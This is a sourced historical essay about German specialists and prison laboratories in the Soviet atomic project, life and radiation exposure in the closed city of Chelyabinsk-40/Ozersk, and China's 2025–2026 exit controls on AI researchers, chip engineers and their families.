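Both sides had reasons to exaggerate when describing the German role. The CIA relied on returned specialists, who thought their own work important and had seen little of anyone else's. Soviet officials had been through a campaign against admiration for the West, and Soviet scientists resented the Germans. In 1948 members of the Academy's institutes complained that Zavenyagin preferred German advice to theirs, and he arranged for Beria to see how productive Riehl's group was. Russian authorities were later more open. Rosatom, the state nuclear company, published previously secret documents about the Germans' work (The Moscow Times, 2019).

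The CIA praised the heavy water plant at Norilsk, in the far north, which the chemist Max Volmer and his group had designed, but Oleynikov shows that the plant was a failure. When it started up in the autumn of 1952, impure ammonia filled it with foam, and it remained unreliable and expensive until it was ordered shut in 1962. Most of the CIA's witnesses had lost access to secret work by the end of 1952, so few of them could have known about these problems. The agency also underestimated Steenbeck's centrifuge, treating it as merely one feasible method, although it later shaped enrichment plants in Europe and Japan.

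The CIA argued that the Germans freed Soviet scientists for more sensitive tasks, particularly weapons, which would have been valuable to a project so short of physicists. But the agency found that the project also set up all-Soviet groups to work on the same problems as the Germans. These groups received the Germans' results and seldom if ever shared their own. This arrangement trained Soviet staff and checked the Germans' work, but it used up some of the labour the Germans had saved.

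The Soviet claim that the German contribution was insignificant is hardest to defend for uranium metal, since the state is unlikely to have rewarded Riehl so highly for insignificant work. The claim is more reasonable for the first bomb's design, which was American, and for enriched uranium, which that bomb did not need. The Germans' work probably brought the first bomb forward by months rather than years, not counting the ore and equipment that the Soviet Union took from Germany.

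### Laboratory B

The laboratory at Sungul, known as Laboratory B, was a sharashka (a prison research laboratory) about 20 miles from the plutonium plant at Chelyabinsk-40. It opened in 1946 in a former sanatorium, and its director was a security colonel, Alexander Uralets. At its peak it had nearly 300 employees. Most of the Soviet scientists were political prisoners or exiles, and 15 Germans worked there in the early 1950s.

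The best-known prisoner at Sungul was the geneticist Nikolai Timofeev-Resovskij. The Soviet government had sent him to a brain research institute in Berlin in 1925, where he built up a famous genetics department and stayed through the war. The NKVD arrested him in September 1945. He was sentenced to ten years and sent to a camp at Karaganda in Kazakhstan, where malnutrition damaged his eyesight. Zavenyagin wanted him for the bomb project and had him brought to Sungul in 1947. According to Guskova's *German Specialists in Soviet Atomic Project* (2012), other Soviet citizens who had worked in Germany during the war and were then imprisoned also took part in this research.

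At Sungul he ran the radiobiology department, which studied how radiation affects living things. Three colleagues from Berlin, Hans-Joachim Born, Alexander Catsch and Karl Zimmer, joined him in December 1947. After receiving a letter in his handwriting, his wife came from Berlin with their son in 1948. The family's house was as good as those planned for the German scientists.

A sharashka could motivate people with modest rewards because the state had already made the alternative so bad. If Timofeev-Resovskij had refused or stopped working, he would probably have been sent back to the camps. A house, a laboratory and the company of his family, which a free professor would have taken for granted, were enormous improvements. Steenbeck, a German prisoner, had a similar experience. He wrote from a camp to the NKVD about his scientific background, and by November 1945 he was at a dacha near Moscow,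 being fed cream to restore his health.

Release was a less dependable reward. Timofeev-Resovskij still had to serve his sentence after moving to Sungul, though under different conditions. Sergei Voznesensky, who headed the radiochemistry department, had been a prisoner since 1941 and had led research for the NKVD since 1943. The authorities cleared his name only in May 1953, two months after Stalin's death, so the change of leadership probably helped him more than his work did. Yuri Krutkov, a theoretical physicist and former convict, worked with Hertz and Barwich on the control of diffusion plants. In 1951 the three shared a Stalin Prize of 100,000 roubles, of which the two Germans received 40,000 each and Krutkov received 20,000.

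Despite the comfortable conditions, one of the CIA's informants thought Timofeev-Resovskij defeatist and uninterested in his work. The laboratory won no Stalin Prizes, but that is a poor measure of how hard its prisoners worked, because they had hardly any equipment for the first two years. In early 1948 the management was inventing simple tasks to keep people busy.

Later the plutonium plant supplied highly radioactive liquid waste in steel canisters, some of which leaked. Born's group separated the waste into strontium, caesium and other elements, which colleagues used to study how radiation affected animals. Catsch looked for compounds that could remove radioactive substances from bone. The scientists handled dangerous material with crude forceps, and some Soviet workers received up to 20 times the permitted dose. As compensation, people working with such materials got extra milk, frequent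 blood tests and two more weeks of holiday. The results of the research probably helped the Soviet Union set up its own health and safety research.

The laboratory also protected genetics research for a time. Timofeev-Resovskij continued his experiments on inheritance for more than a year after Lysenko's victory in August 1948. After outside criticism reached Uralets, he stopped all genetic research in the winter of 1949–50. A younger scientist, Nikolai Luchnik, continued the work with plants but described it as research on the effects of radiation on cells.

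### What captives could not work on

The project divided the work so that the captives learned as little as possible about the bomb itself.

| Field | Work for Germans and prisoners | Work for trusted Soviet staff |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium and plutonium | Purifying uranium and making metal | Building and running the production reactors |
| Enrichment | Barriers, measuring instruments, theory, centrifuges | Building and running the plants |
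| Other reactors | Research on beryllium and liquid-metal cooling | The final results and the first power station |
| Radiation | Biological effects, separating waste | Producing plutonium |
| Weapons | None that is confirmed | Design and testing at Arzamas-16 |

Soviet officials made exceptions to secrecy when they badly needed the Germans' help. The CIA believed that the authorities kept the Germans from learning about production plants, but Hertz, Barwich and Thiessen spent over a month inside one. Flerov also visited Sukhumi in 1945 and described the danger of plutonium exploding too early, apparently hoping for ideas. Oleynikov considers this the closest the German groups came to bomb design. The rules grew stricter later. Burr (2018), in *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957*, quotes a CIA finding that by 1951 the Germans at Obninsk were "increasingly excluded from the main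 work of the institute".

The limits on their work suited some of the Germans. At a meeting in August 1945, Beria told Ardenne that his new institute must build an atomic bomb. Ardenne realised that anyone who built one would never see Germany again, so he offered to enrich uranium and leave the bomb to the Russians. The officials discussed this for half an hour and agreed.

The authorities also let the Germans' knowledge go out of date before releasing them. In the autumn of 1952 they gathered most of the scientists at Sukhumi, took them off secret work and allowed them to publish. The first group went home in March 1955, and nearly all the others followed by the end of the year. The CIA thought the Germans could have contributed much more if the Soviet Union had kept them and brought them into the military programme, but that the authorities had decided not to take the security risk.

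There was a real risk that returning scientists would reveal Soviet secrets, as British and American intelligence ran Operation DRAGON to identify them, find out when they were coming home and question them. At dinner with American experts in Amsterdam in 1957, Barwich would not discuss diffusion technology, saying he had promised the Soviets to keep it secret. He defected to the West in 1964, twelve years after the Germans at Sukhumi had lost access to secret work.

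## Chelyabinsk-40: from forced construction to residents who chose to stay closed

The radioactive waste studied at Sungul came from Chelyabinsk-40, now Ozersk, the closed city where the project made its plutonium. Prisoners and conscripts built the city under guard. Until about 1953, the people who ran its plant lived badly and took enormous doses of radiation. For most of the next four decades they lived better than almost anyone around them, and when the government asked in 1989 and 1999 whether to open the city, they said no. Because the fence remained while the state's treatment of the people behind it changed greatly, the city's history helps to show what kept them there.

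### Prisoners and soldiers

Construction of the first production reactor began in November 1945, according to *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth*, a study of the city's residents. The plant extracted its first weapons-grade plutonium in February 1949, and the last of its five reactors started up in September 1952.

Unlike Arzamas-16, which grew up around an old monastery town, Chelyabinsk-40 was built where no town existed. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, which relies heavily on the historian Kate Brown's *Plutopia* (2013), writes that the NKVD general Yakov Rapoport ordered construction at a spot where two footpaths crossed in the woods. Gulag prisoners first had to prepare a building site, then build a road, and then build somewhere to live. By Brown's figures, camp inmates made up 23 per cent of the Soviet labour force outside farming,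 so using them for this work was not unusual.

Letting prisoners see a secret plant was a security risk, so officials had orders to use only trusted ones. This ruled out Germans, prisoners of war, hardened criminals, political prisoners, Ukrainians and people from the Baltic republics. The police seem to have worried most about anyone with foreign ties or a grudge against Soviet rule. But officials did not follow the orders strictly, probably because they were in a hurry and the list excluded a large part of the camps' population.

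Zhores Medvedev believes that the project relied on the kind of people the order excluded. In The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb*, he argues that the only prisoners with the skills to build nuclear plants quickly were Soviet citizens whom the Germans had taken for years of forced labour in German industry. The Soviet government treated such work as a crime. According to Medvedev, it sent most of the returnees to labour camps, including a secret system of camps that Beria ran for the atomic project. He quotes CIA documents reporting that Chelyabinsk-40 held about 60,000 convicts in 1956, along with 25,000 former soldiers of General Vlasov, who had collaborated with the Germans.

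The CIA's figures look too high, because the entire project had a little over 200,000 construction workers in 1951 and 85,000 would be a lot for one site. Medvedev's own claim that the project used millions of prisoners is also hard to reconcile with the official total of about 600,000 people of every kind in 1951. He admits that few witnesses survived the camps, and he bases part of his case on how well the prisoners built. He is more convincing when he argues that the project needed skilled prisoners, since the uranium combine in Central Asia also chose its prisoners for their trades.

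Prisoners who had worked on a secret plant could reveal its location once they were released. Medvedev quotes Sakharov on how the authorities handled this at Sarov. After about 50 former soldiers escaped from the camp there, three divisions of Interior Ministry troops surrounded and killed them. The authorities then replaced the prisoners serving long sentences, who had nothing to lose, with men serving shorter ones, who had less reason to rebel but would soon be free to talk. When these men finished their sentences, the authorities sent them into permanent exile in Magadan, in the far north-east, which Sakharov called "completely illegal". It is uncertain whether prisoners from Chelyabinsk-40 were also sent to Magadan, though its managers also needed to keep the plant's location secret.

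Conscript soldiers also built the city and later cleaned up after its accidents. On 29 September 1957 a storage tank of nuclear waste exploded at the plant. According to a secret report made public in 1993 and cited by Medvedev, the contaminated zone included the quarters of military construction units and prison camps. An Interior Ministry report recorded 1,007 irradiated soldiers, some with doses above 50 roentgens (roughly half a gray). Guards shaved the prisoners, gave them fresh clothes and marched them to trucks. A 1991 law entitled victims of radiation accidents to compensation. The newspaper Rossiiskaya Gazeta looked into the claims from the 1957 accident and found hundreds of applicants but no former prisoners.

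### Plutonium workers under Stalin

Free employees, most of them very young, ran the reactors and the chemical plant. Party recruiters and security officers chose people for Chelyabinsk-40 as they did for the rest of the project. *Dose rate effect on mortality from ischemic heart disease*, one of many medical studies of these workers, gives an average age at hiring of 24.9 years. About a quarter were women. Young recruits had less personal history for the police to check, and fewer of them had families to house. This may be why recruiters chose them, but the medical records don't give the reasons.

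Living conditions can't have drawn people to the city. It lacked basic infrastructure, many people drank heavily, and, according to the museum, conditions did not improve until after Stalin's death in 1953. The exception was the special food supplied to plutonium workers. Military officials governed the city in place of the party committee that ran an ordinary Soviet town, so residents lacked even the small say in local affairs that party members had elsewhere.

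The main danger was radiation. Grays measure the energy a body absorbs from radiation and sieverts measure the likely harm, but for gamma rays the two are about equal. International guidelines now limit radiation workers to an average of 0.02 sieverts a year. According to *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation, 1953–2010*, the average external dose at the plant was around 0.2 grays a year or higher until 1953, roughly ten times today's limit or more. *Risk of malignant skin neoplasms in a cohort of workers* gives an average of 0.3 sieverts for 1951.

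Individual doses varied widely around these averages. Over their whole careers, 35 per cent of workers received less than 0.1 sieverts from gamma rays, while 17 per cent received more than 1 sievert. A few accumulated as much as 10 grays, which would have killed them if they had received it all at once. Many also breathed in plutonium dust, especially from 1949 to 1958, when the plant had no personal equipment to protect their lungs. *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models* compares the workers with the Japanese atomic bomb survivors whom doctors have followed since the war. On average, the plutonium workers received a larger external dose than the survivors. They also received far more than workers at Hanford, the American plutonium plant in Washington state.

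The same study attributes the high doses to inadequate knowledge of radioactive materials. Brown puts more blame on the managers. Spent reactor fuel loses much of its radioactivity in a cooling pond, where the recommended time was 90 days. For many years the Soviet plant took fuel out early, which sped up production but released far more radioactive iodine. Ignorance and haste probably both contributed. Nobody in 1949 could have known the long-term effects of such doses, but average doses fell after 1953, when the Soviet Union already had several working bombs, which suggests that managers could protect workers better once the pressure eased.

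*Risk of stomach cancer incidence in a cohort of Mayak PA workers* reports that about 55 per cent of the Mayak plant workers it followed had started between 1948 and 1958, when conditions were at their worst. The averages cover only the plant's own employees, whom it monitored. They leave out temporary workers, whom Brown found the plant did not monitor. Tens of thousands of them came to build or clean up, and they often took the heaviest doses before they left.

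The limits on leaving also affected people outside the fence. An official in Diveyevo, a village near Sarov, recalled that in the 1950s "our relatives went off and we wouldn't see them for years".

### Better flats after 1953

Under Nikita Khrushchev the government began to care more about how people lived. Architects designed new apartments, shops and cinemas for Chelyabinsk-40. Residents got a five-day working week, holidays, and resorts that admitted only nuclear workers. By Brown's figures, they at one point owned two to twenty times as many cars and appliances as the average Soviet citizen.

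The state could now fill posts in other closed cities, too, by making them attractive. *Security Falters in Decaying Atomic City*, a 1994 Moscow Times report from outside Sarov, recalls that Moscow supplied the ten atomic cities directly, so Sarov had bananas, oranges and chocolate while the rest of the country faced shortages. "They used to live like kings compared to us," said the mayor of the nearby town of Arzamas. In their introduction to Tikhonov's *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex* (2001), a survey for the Carnegie Endowment, Alexander Pikayev and Jon Wolfsthal describe these privileges as compensation for living in remote places. They add that higher pay and generally free housing allowed nuclear enterprises to attract top graduates from the best universities.

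The state sent an 18-year-old conscript named Lev to Chelyabinsk-40 to help clean up after the 1957 explosion. When his service ended, he stayed because living standards were higher there than in his home town of Sverdlovsk. He trained as an engineer, worked at a plant that recycled nuclear waste, and died of cancer in 1985. His elder daughter spent her life in institutions with a brain disease that the family linked to his radiation exposure. His younger daughter, Nadezhda Kutepova, who later campaigned for radiation victims, told the story in *Do you glow in the dark?* (2024), published by the Russian human rights group OVD-Info.

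The explosion spread radioactive material over about 20,000 square kilometres. Within a month the authorities evacuated some 12,000 people from 23 villages, burned their property and destroyed their livestock. Most Soviet citizens learned nothing about it until 1989.

### Kate Brown's argument

Brown compared Ozersk with Richland, the town the American government created for Hanford's workers. She wanted to know how the two towns' plutonium plants had produced no significant whistleblowers for decades, although hundreds of thousands of people had built and run each plant over the years. In a 2013 talk, which the Wilson Center's *Plutopia* summarises, she argued that fences and secret police, the usual answer, were only part of the explanation. She said managers in both countries had learned that the best route to security was a prosperous, apparently classless town, where getting a place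 was like winning "the golden ticket".

Residents could see how people lived in neighbouring towns and knew how much they stood to lose. Medical staff reassured them that they were healthier than the national average. In Brown's account, they were happy to give up rights in exchange for material security. The rights they gave up included a say in how their town was run and, in practice, any control over how much radiation they and their children received.

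Richland is the best evidence that terror can't fully explain the silence in Ozersk, because it had no labour camps and no NKVD, yet its people also kept quiet. The comparison is less useful for separating the effects of comfort and patriotism, because both towns had plenty of each.

Some residents describe life there much as Brown does. Konstantin, who grew up in Chelyabinsk-40, remembered thinking as a child that "city" meant a protected place that swindlers, beggars and former prisoners could not enter. At six, he was shocked to see an old woman begging in another town. Another resident said that people in Ozersk got "the best of everything for free".

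Others valued things they could not buy. Nikolai Rabotnov remembered being sure that inside "our barbed labyrinth" he breathed the air of freedom. Another resident was proud that the state trusted people like him to live and work there. Brown acknowledges this, describing the residents as patriotic about work they considered vital to national defence. But a resident who felt honoured to live behind the fence may not have thought he was giving up his freedom or anything else.

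A bargain also requires people to know what they are giving up. When Kutepova was a child, her mother told her not to sit in the snow because it was dirty, though it looked white. Years later Kutepova realised that her mother had meant radioactive but could not say the word. A neighbour once ran up to her shouting because she was sweeping dust. Adults evidently knew enough to protect their children, and knew not to explain why.

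People born in the city had not agreed to any exchange. A younger resident, whom OVD-Info calls Nastya, learned that other cities had no checkpoints when she visited Nizhny Tagil at 16. Growing up, she was told to say to outsiders that she came from Chelyabinsk, and not to ask questions. In her family and many others, cancer and its connection with the plant were taboo. In Northwest News Network's *Twin Atomic Cities* (2013), Brown said that some Russians affected by the contamination called themselves "White Mice" because they believed the government had experimented on them.

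The health statistics could mislead even well-informed residents. The museum reports that life expectancy in Chelyabinsk-65, as the city was later called, was above the national average. Brown calls this picture of health a mirage. Most residents were young and well fed and had their own doctors, so they should have been healthier than other people. Temporary workers who had been exposed to radiation also moved away, so the city's statistics did not reflect later harm to their health.

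Plutonium production harmed many people who got none of the closed city's comforts. About 28,000 lived along the Techa River, where the plant dumped most of its contaminated waste from 1949 to 1951. They drank the water, washed in it and used it on their farms, and many belonged to ethnic minorities. Soviet doctors eventually diagnosed chronic radiation syndrome in these communities. Officials blamed the villagers' illnesses on heavy drinking, inbreeding or "radiophobia". When Kutepova later represented Techa villagers in court, they at first saw her as a privileged girl from the closed town.

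Residents also had legal reasons to keep quiet. By Kutepova's account, until 2013 everyone who lived in or entered a closed nuclear city automatically held a security clearance, so the authorities could accuse anyone there of disclosing state secrets. Kutepova campaigned against the rule for years before the government dropped it. In 2015 state television accused her of espionage, and she fled Russia with three of her children. If speaking about the plant was still this risky long after Stalin, fear probably did more to keep residents silent in the 1950s than an explanation based on privileges such as cars and apartments would suggest.

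Brown's argument therefore fits adults who chose to stay after 1953 better than it fits the plant's first workers, who had poor housing and little choice. It explains Lev's case very well, but not why his daughter grew up thinking that the snow was dirty.

### Voting for the fence

The government polled residents in 1989 and 1999 on whether to open the city, and both times they voted to keep it closed. Half of the nuclear scientists said they would not stay if it opened. The museum takes these results from Brown's book and does not give the size of either majority.

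In 1949 Stalin's officials used the fence to keep workers in as well as strangers out. After 1991 residents of closed cities could generally come and go, while other Russians still needed a permit to enter. Residents who voted for the fence in 1999 were therefore voting to keep other people out without being confined themselves, which makes the result much less surprising.

Closed status also brought tax benefits. *The Closed Nuclear Cities* (Sokova, 2008) describes 1997 to 1999 as an "off-shore" period, when closed cities could keep all the taxes they collected and grant federal tax breaks to businesses that registered there. Opening Ozersk would have put such privileges at risk, so the 1999 result fits Brown's emphasis on material security even though the old supplies had ended by then.

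From 2004 the FSB, the KGB's successor, stopped issuing entry permits to people from closed cities who had served prison sentences. Konstantin had counted former prisoners among the dangerous outsiders, but those now shut out were his neighbours' sons. Mothers tried to smuggle their sons home, and the police arrested the sons and removed them from the city. Many former prisoners camped on the garden plots outside the city, which led to gang violence. Kutepova's organisation, Planet of Hope, won a case about them at the European Court of Human Rights in 2011, and Russian courts then began to let them back.

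Later surveys also found that residents were loyal to the plant. In 2006 Rosatom, the state nuclear company, commissioned a survey of about a thousand people in Ozersk. Roughly 70 per cent trusted the plant on environmental safety. Two-thirds blamed the authorities rather than the plant for the dumping in the Techa and the explosion of 1957. More than half were worried about their health but put their illnesses down to stress and poor medical care.

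Rosatom owned the plant, however, and no independent researcher could check the results. Two years earlier, Planet of Hope had arranged for sociologists from St Petersburg to study attitudes in closed cities. The city administration cancelled the study, and the FSB told one of the sociologists, Olga Tsepilova, that she would probably be charged with treason. Kutepova told Bellona, an environmental organisation, that independent scientists had never studied any closed nuclear city. In fact, Tikhonov had surveyed five of them, though not Ozersk.

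The polls of 1989, 1999 and 2006 all came from the government or the plant's owner, in a city where, as Nastya put it, the FSB has a file on everyone, so people may have given the safe answer. But The Guardian's *The graveyard of the Earth* (2016) also found that most residents did not want to leave, although they knew that their water was contaminated and their berries poisoned. They had been born and married there and considered themselves Russia's "chosen ones". Most residents probably did want to keep the fence, though fear may have inflated the majority in the polls.

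### When the money stopped

In the early 1990s the closed cities lost most of their federal funding and had almost nothing to replace it. Police control also weakened. If only high pay and tight controls had kept scientists there, a large share of them should have left.

In 1994, The Moscow Times found that scientists who had once spent years locked inside Sarov now travelled freely, and the system for monitoring them seemed to have broken down. Salaries ran between 300,000 and 500,000 roubles a month and arrived about six weeks late. In June 1993, a group of scientists had written an open letter to President Boris Yeltsin, warning that the city would come close to collapse without more money. A year later, the deputy mayor reported no steady improvement.

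Yury Bragin, a 36-year-old with a doctorate in physics, had worked in Sarov for twelve years before he opened a small brewery in a nearby village. "Science is finished," he told a reporter. Most of the active people had gone into business, and many of the young had left. But Bragin still lived in Sarov and commuted to his brewery, and he said all his friends were still there too. On the way he drove past 12,000 garden plots where residents grew vegetables. The editor of an Arzamas newspaper remembered meeting the head of a leading laboratory in 1992 who spent his evenings digging potatoes for his family.

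Scientists could therefore give up weapons work without leaving the city. A physicist who brewed beer still counted as a resident, so the number who stayed in the city doesn't show how many the laboratories retained. Pikayev and Wolfsthal were as worried about recruitment as about departures. They warned that Russia would struggle to find and train a new generation of specialists, and that the skills of its nuclear experts were already declining.

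Some people protested instead. In *Russia's Ten Nuclear Cities*, Sokova reports repeated strikes over unpaid wages in the mid-1990s. Under Stalin, the strikers at Obninsk had gone to prison.

### Who wanted to leave

Tikhonov, a sociologist of migration, surveyed Sarov and four other nuclear cities for the Carnegie Endowment. He found that more than 62 per cent of employees earned less than 50 dollars a month. He also surveyed three missile enterprises, which are a useful comparison because their towns were less isolated and less restricted.

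| Answers in Tikhonov's survey | Nuclear cities | Missile enterprises |
|---|---|---|
| Had taken a second job | 58% | 28% |
| Reported worse conditions than in 1992 | 89% | 67% |
| Would like to work abroad (nuclear) or emigrate (missile) | 14% | 25% |

The nuclear specialists seem to have been worse off than the missile specialists, but fewer of them wanted to go abroad. Part of the difference may come from the questions, since working abroad is not the same as emigrating. Nuclear specialists may also have expected more trouble from the security service if they applied to leave. Or perhaps decades in a fenced city, with free housing and their whole family nearby, had made them more attached to the place.

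Low pay alone did not make people leave in the 1990s, because they also needed somewhere better to go. The rest of Russia was in crisis too, and a specialist in plutonium chemistry had few prospects of finding another job nearby. The economic collapse left people with poor alternatives to staying, as the state had done under Stalin, partly by force.

The survey could reach only people who had stayed, so it underestimates how many had wanted to leave. Pikayev said in Dawn's *Leftover nuclear nightmares* (2001) that many scientists had left the closed cities, fortunately for the West. That is hard to reconcile with an introduction he co-wrote the same year, which mentions one group's attempt to leave and no concrete evidence of others. In the introduction, he may have been thinking only of departures to countries that wanted weapons. The group it describes were missile experts from Miass who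 boarded a plane for North Korea in 1992, and the authorities took them off it at a Moscow airport. Exit controls had weakened by then, but they still worked when officials knew whom to look for.

Even 14 per cent alarmed Western governments, since a country that wanted a bomb would need only a few good people. Six per cent of the nuclear respondents said they would move "any place at all". One said that only the pay mattered, because he would be "working, not robbing or killing".

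### Paying scientists to stay

Western governments tried to replace some of the money the Russian state no longer paid. In 1991 the American senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar sponsored a programme to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. It could also pay former weapons scientists for peaceful work. The International Science and Technology Center in Moscow gave grants for civilian research. People at the time called such centres "dating services" between Western funds and Soviet experts. The center's founders expected the Russian economy to provide other jobs within a reasonable time, but almost ten years later it still had not.

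In September 1998 the American and Russian governments signed the Nuclear Cities Initiative, which aimed to create lasting civilian jobs in the closed nuclear cities. The agreement covered all ten, including Ozersk, but work began in Sarov, Snezhinsk and Zheleznogorsk. Sokova lists some successes, such as computing centres in Sarov and Snezhinsk and plans to make dialysis machines on the site of a warhead factory. The funding was small for cities with several hundred thousand inhabitants in total. The programme started with 15 million dollars in 1999, and Congress limited the next year's funding to 7.5 million. American auditors found that 70 per cent of the money had been spent in the United States.

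Residents wanted the fence to keep strangers out, but it also kept out employers who might have given them work. Private investors could not easily visit a closed city, and most of the cities were remote. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development made more than 100 million dollars available for loans to small businesses in the closed cities, but by April 2001 businesses in the three pilot cities had borrowed only about 1.5 million.

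It is hard to know how many scientists the programmes kept at home. Sokova considers the early research grants crucial temporary support, which is plausible because most nuclear employees then earned less than 50 dollars a month. But most people in the cities never received a grant, and most of them stayed anyway.

The government could not easily give up the closed cities either. As Yeltsin set out for Krasnoyarsk-26, another plutonium city, he said that both the city and its plant must close and that the only difficulty was what to do with the people. The Moscow Times' *Russia Just Can't Close This Once-Closed City* reports that after arriving in Siberia he said he had misspoken and that neither could close.

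### What the science cities became

Economists have since studied whether the Soviet Union's concentration of scientists had lasting effects. In *The Long-Run Effects of R&D Place-Based Policies*, Schweiger, Stepanov and Zacchia (2022) compared Russian science cities with places that had been similar when the state founded the cities, because planners may have picked places that were already promising. They found that the science cities are more innovative and productive than their matches, and have more highly skilled workers and higher salaries.

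The advantage survived the cuts in government support for research after 1991, which Schweiger and colleagues call massive. They rule out differences in public spending as the explanation and attribute the advantage partly to persistence and partly to the benefits that skilled people and firms get from being near each other. On this evidence, the loss of people and pay in the 1990s did not destroy the science cities as a group, although it ended many careers.

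The matching can't account for everything planners knew about a site in the 1940s or 1950s. The results also describe science cities in general, many of which were open towns that did civilian research, so they are better evidence for bringing scientists together than for closing the towns where they worked.

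## China's controls on AI researchers and chip engineers

For years, China has required nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state firms to get permission before they travel abroad. In 2026 it extended this requirement to selected people who build AI systems at private companies. It also has a secret project in Shenzhen whose engineers work under false names on a machine for making advanced chips. These are the nearest current parallels to the Soviet atomic project, although the reports don't describe the state forcing anyone into the work.

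### From advice to exit approval

The first reported step came in March 2025, when Chinese authorities advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States but did not forbid the trips. The authorities feared data leaks, technology theft and poaching, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. Some engineers at private firms already had to report their foreign travel, though they did not necessarily need approval for it.

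A year later officials stopped two leaders of Manus, a start-up, from leaving China. Manus makes AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision). It began in China in 2022 and soon moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. In December 2025 Meta, the American owner of Facebook, announced that it would buy Manus for about 2 billion dollars. China's commerce ministry began investigating in January. In March the state planning agency summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country.

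This account comes from a Financial Times report based on three unnamed sources, as summarised in The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China*. Neither man had been charged. Mint's *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country* adds that the two could still travel inside China, and that Reuters could not immediately verify the story. In April the authorities ordered Meta and Manus to undo the sale. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country*, published in December 2026, calls the bar temporary but does not give the date it ended.

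Soviet officials similarly stopped Kapitsa from returning to Cambridge at the end of a visit home in 1934. Xiao and Ji also lived abroad, and the Chinese government could hold them only because they came back. But the Soviet government wanted Kapitsa's research, whereas the Chinese authorities were investigating a sale, and nothing suggests that they gave the two founders any work.

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported a much broader control, in an article that also ran in The Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Unnamed sources said that some founders, researchers and executives now needed approval to leave the country, including staff at the e-commerce and AI group Alibaba and the AI laboratory DeepSeek. Officials chose them for their importance to the country, not just for their rank or employer. State firms in China often hold their senior executives'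 passports, but it was unusual for the government to restrict travel by employees of private firms. Bloomberg could not determine how many people the rule covered.

Other outlets repeated the story but seem to have taken it from Bloomberg, so their reports add little evidence. Neither the industry ministry nor the two companies answered Bloomberg's questions. Bloomberg's story is still believable because China already treated its nuclear scientists this way and Bloomberg's sources gave further details in September.

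### What the published rules allow

On 31 July 2026 the government announced a regulation on leaving and entering the country, which took effect on 15 September. In Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), the state news agency wrote mostly about safety warnings for travellers and did not mention technology. Foreign news agencies paid more attention to Article 4, which lists three grounds for barring a Chinese citizen from leaving. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) translates them:

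- The police have detained the person for getting travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally.
- The person has engaged in illegal activities abroad that endanger national security and interests.
- The person has violated export controls, rules on technology trade or similar regulations in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security.

Bans on the first two grounds last between six months and three years. The regulation sets no limit for the third, which matters most to AI researchers. Article 6 requires officials to tell the person in writing why they have imposed a ban and how to challenge it. They can withhold this notice if it could affect national security or a criminal investigation, so a researcher might learn of a ban only at the airport.

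An exit ban under Article 4 is different from the exit approval that Bloomberg described. Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers who analysed the regulation for companies and individuals, write that it creates no new system of exit approval. On their reading, officials may not stop someone from leaving just because of their occupation or employer, and the technology clause applies only to a person who has broken a rule. But Bloomberg's sources said people needed permission because their work was important, whether or not they had done anything wrong. The published regulation does not explain that practice, and it is unclear what would happen at the border to someone on the list who travelled without asking.

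CISTEC (2026), a Japanese centre that advises on trade controls, reads Article 4 more broadly. It connects the article to the Manus case and thinks the article gives officials a clear legal basis for bans wherever national security may be at risk, even if nobody has broken a specific export rule. The wording of the technology clause supports Song and Guan's narrower reading, since it begins with a violation. But they also note that an older exit and entry law already provided a basis for exit restrictions, so officials may not need the new clause.

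The effect of these controls depends on what counts as a violation. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore said in AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that officials could define security and criminal activities vaguely and adjust the definitions easily. He said outsiders would learn how China used these powers only from actual cases. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether conversations, remote access or portable devices could transfer controlled technology abroad. They recommend a legal review before a core team relocates or an employee joins a foreign competitor. An engineer takes his knowledge to a new job, so in a strict reading the move itself could put him at risk of a ban.

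Two ministries then proposed to control more of what AI researchers know, publishing a draft on 16 October that would add 40 technologies to China's export-control list, 23 of them related to AI. According to *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026), the draft covers the source code and weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of products above certain performance thresholds. It exempts open-source technology and research that is already public. Researchers would therefore run less risk by publishing a method than by explaining an unpublished one to a foreign colleague.

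ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters had to start registering transfers of these technologies immediately, before the draft became law, and that no earlier revision of the list had included this requirement. A Reuters source quoted by the Russian technology site CNews (2026) expected the government to adopt the controls by the end of the year. In December the Hindustan Times article referred to unnamed laws that banned the export of frontier models and source code, which may have been a reference to the draft.

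### Spouses and children

On 28 September 2026, two weeks after the exit regulation took effect, Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reported that direct relatives, such as spouses and children, of certain AI and chip executives also needed approval to go abroad, even for short trips. It was not a complete ban. Officials had told several people about the requirement and planned to add more names over time, but Bloomberg's sources did not know whether it covered the families of everyone already on the list. China had previously applied similar rules to the families of nuclear scientists and state executives.

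A researcher who is the only one in his family needing exit approval could take his wife and children to a conference abroad and not return, as Gamow and his wife did in 1933. Requiring permission for his family too lets officials keep at least one of them at home whenever he travels. Bloomberg's sources did not give this as the reason, but it would explain why officials cared about relatives who know nothing about AI.

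The Russian security news site SecurityLab (2026) notes that the exit regulation does not describe these family restrictions as a separate category, and that the government has not published the posts, companies or criteria involved. A family would have to wait for an official to tell them whether the rule applied.

| Control | Date | Basis for what is known |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to AI leaders not to visit the United States | March 2025 | Press reports; no published order |
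| Bar on two Manus founders leaving China | March 2026 | Three unnamed people |
| Exit approval for selected staff at private AI firms | Reported May 2026 | Unnamed people |
| Exit bans for violating technology-export rules | In force 15 September 2026 | Published regulation |
| Exit approval for some spouses and children | Reported 28 September 2026 | Unnamed people |
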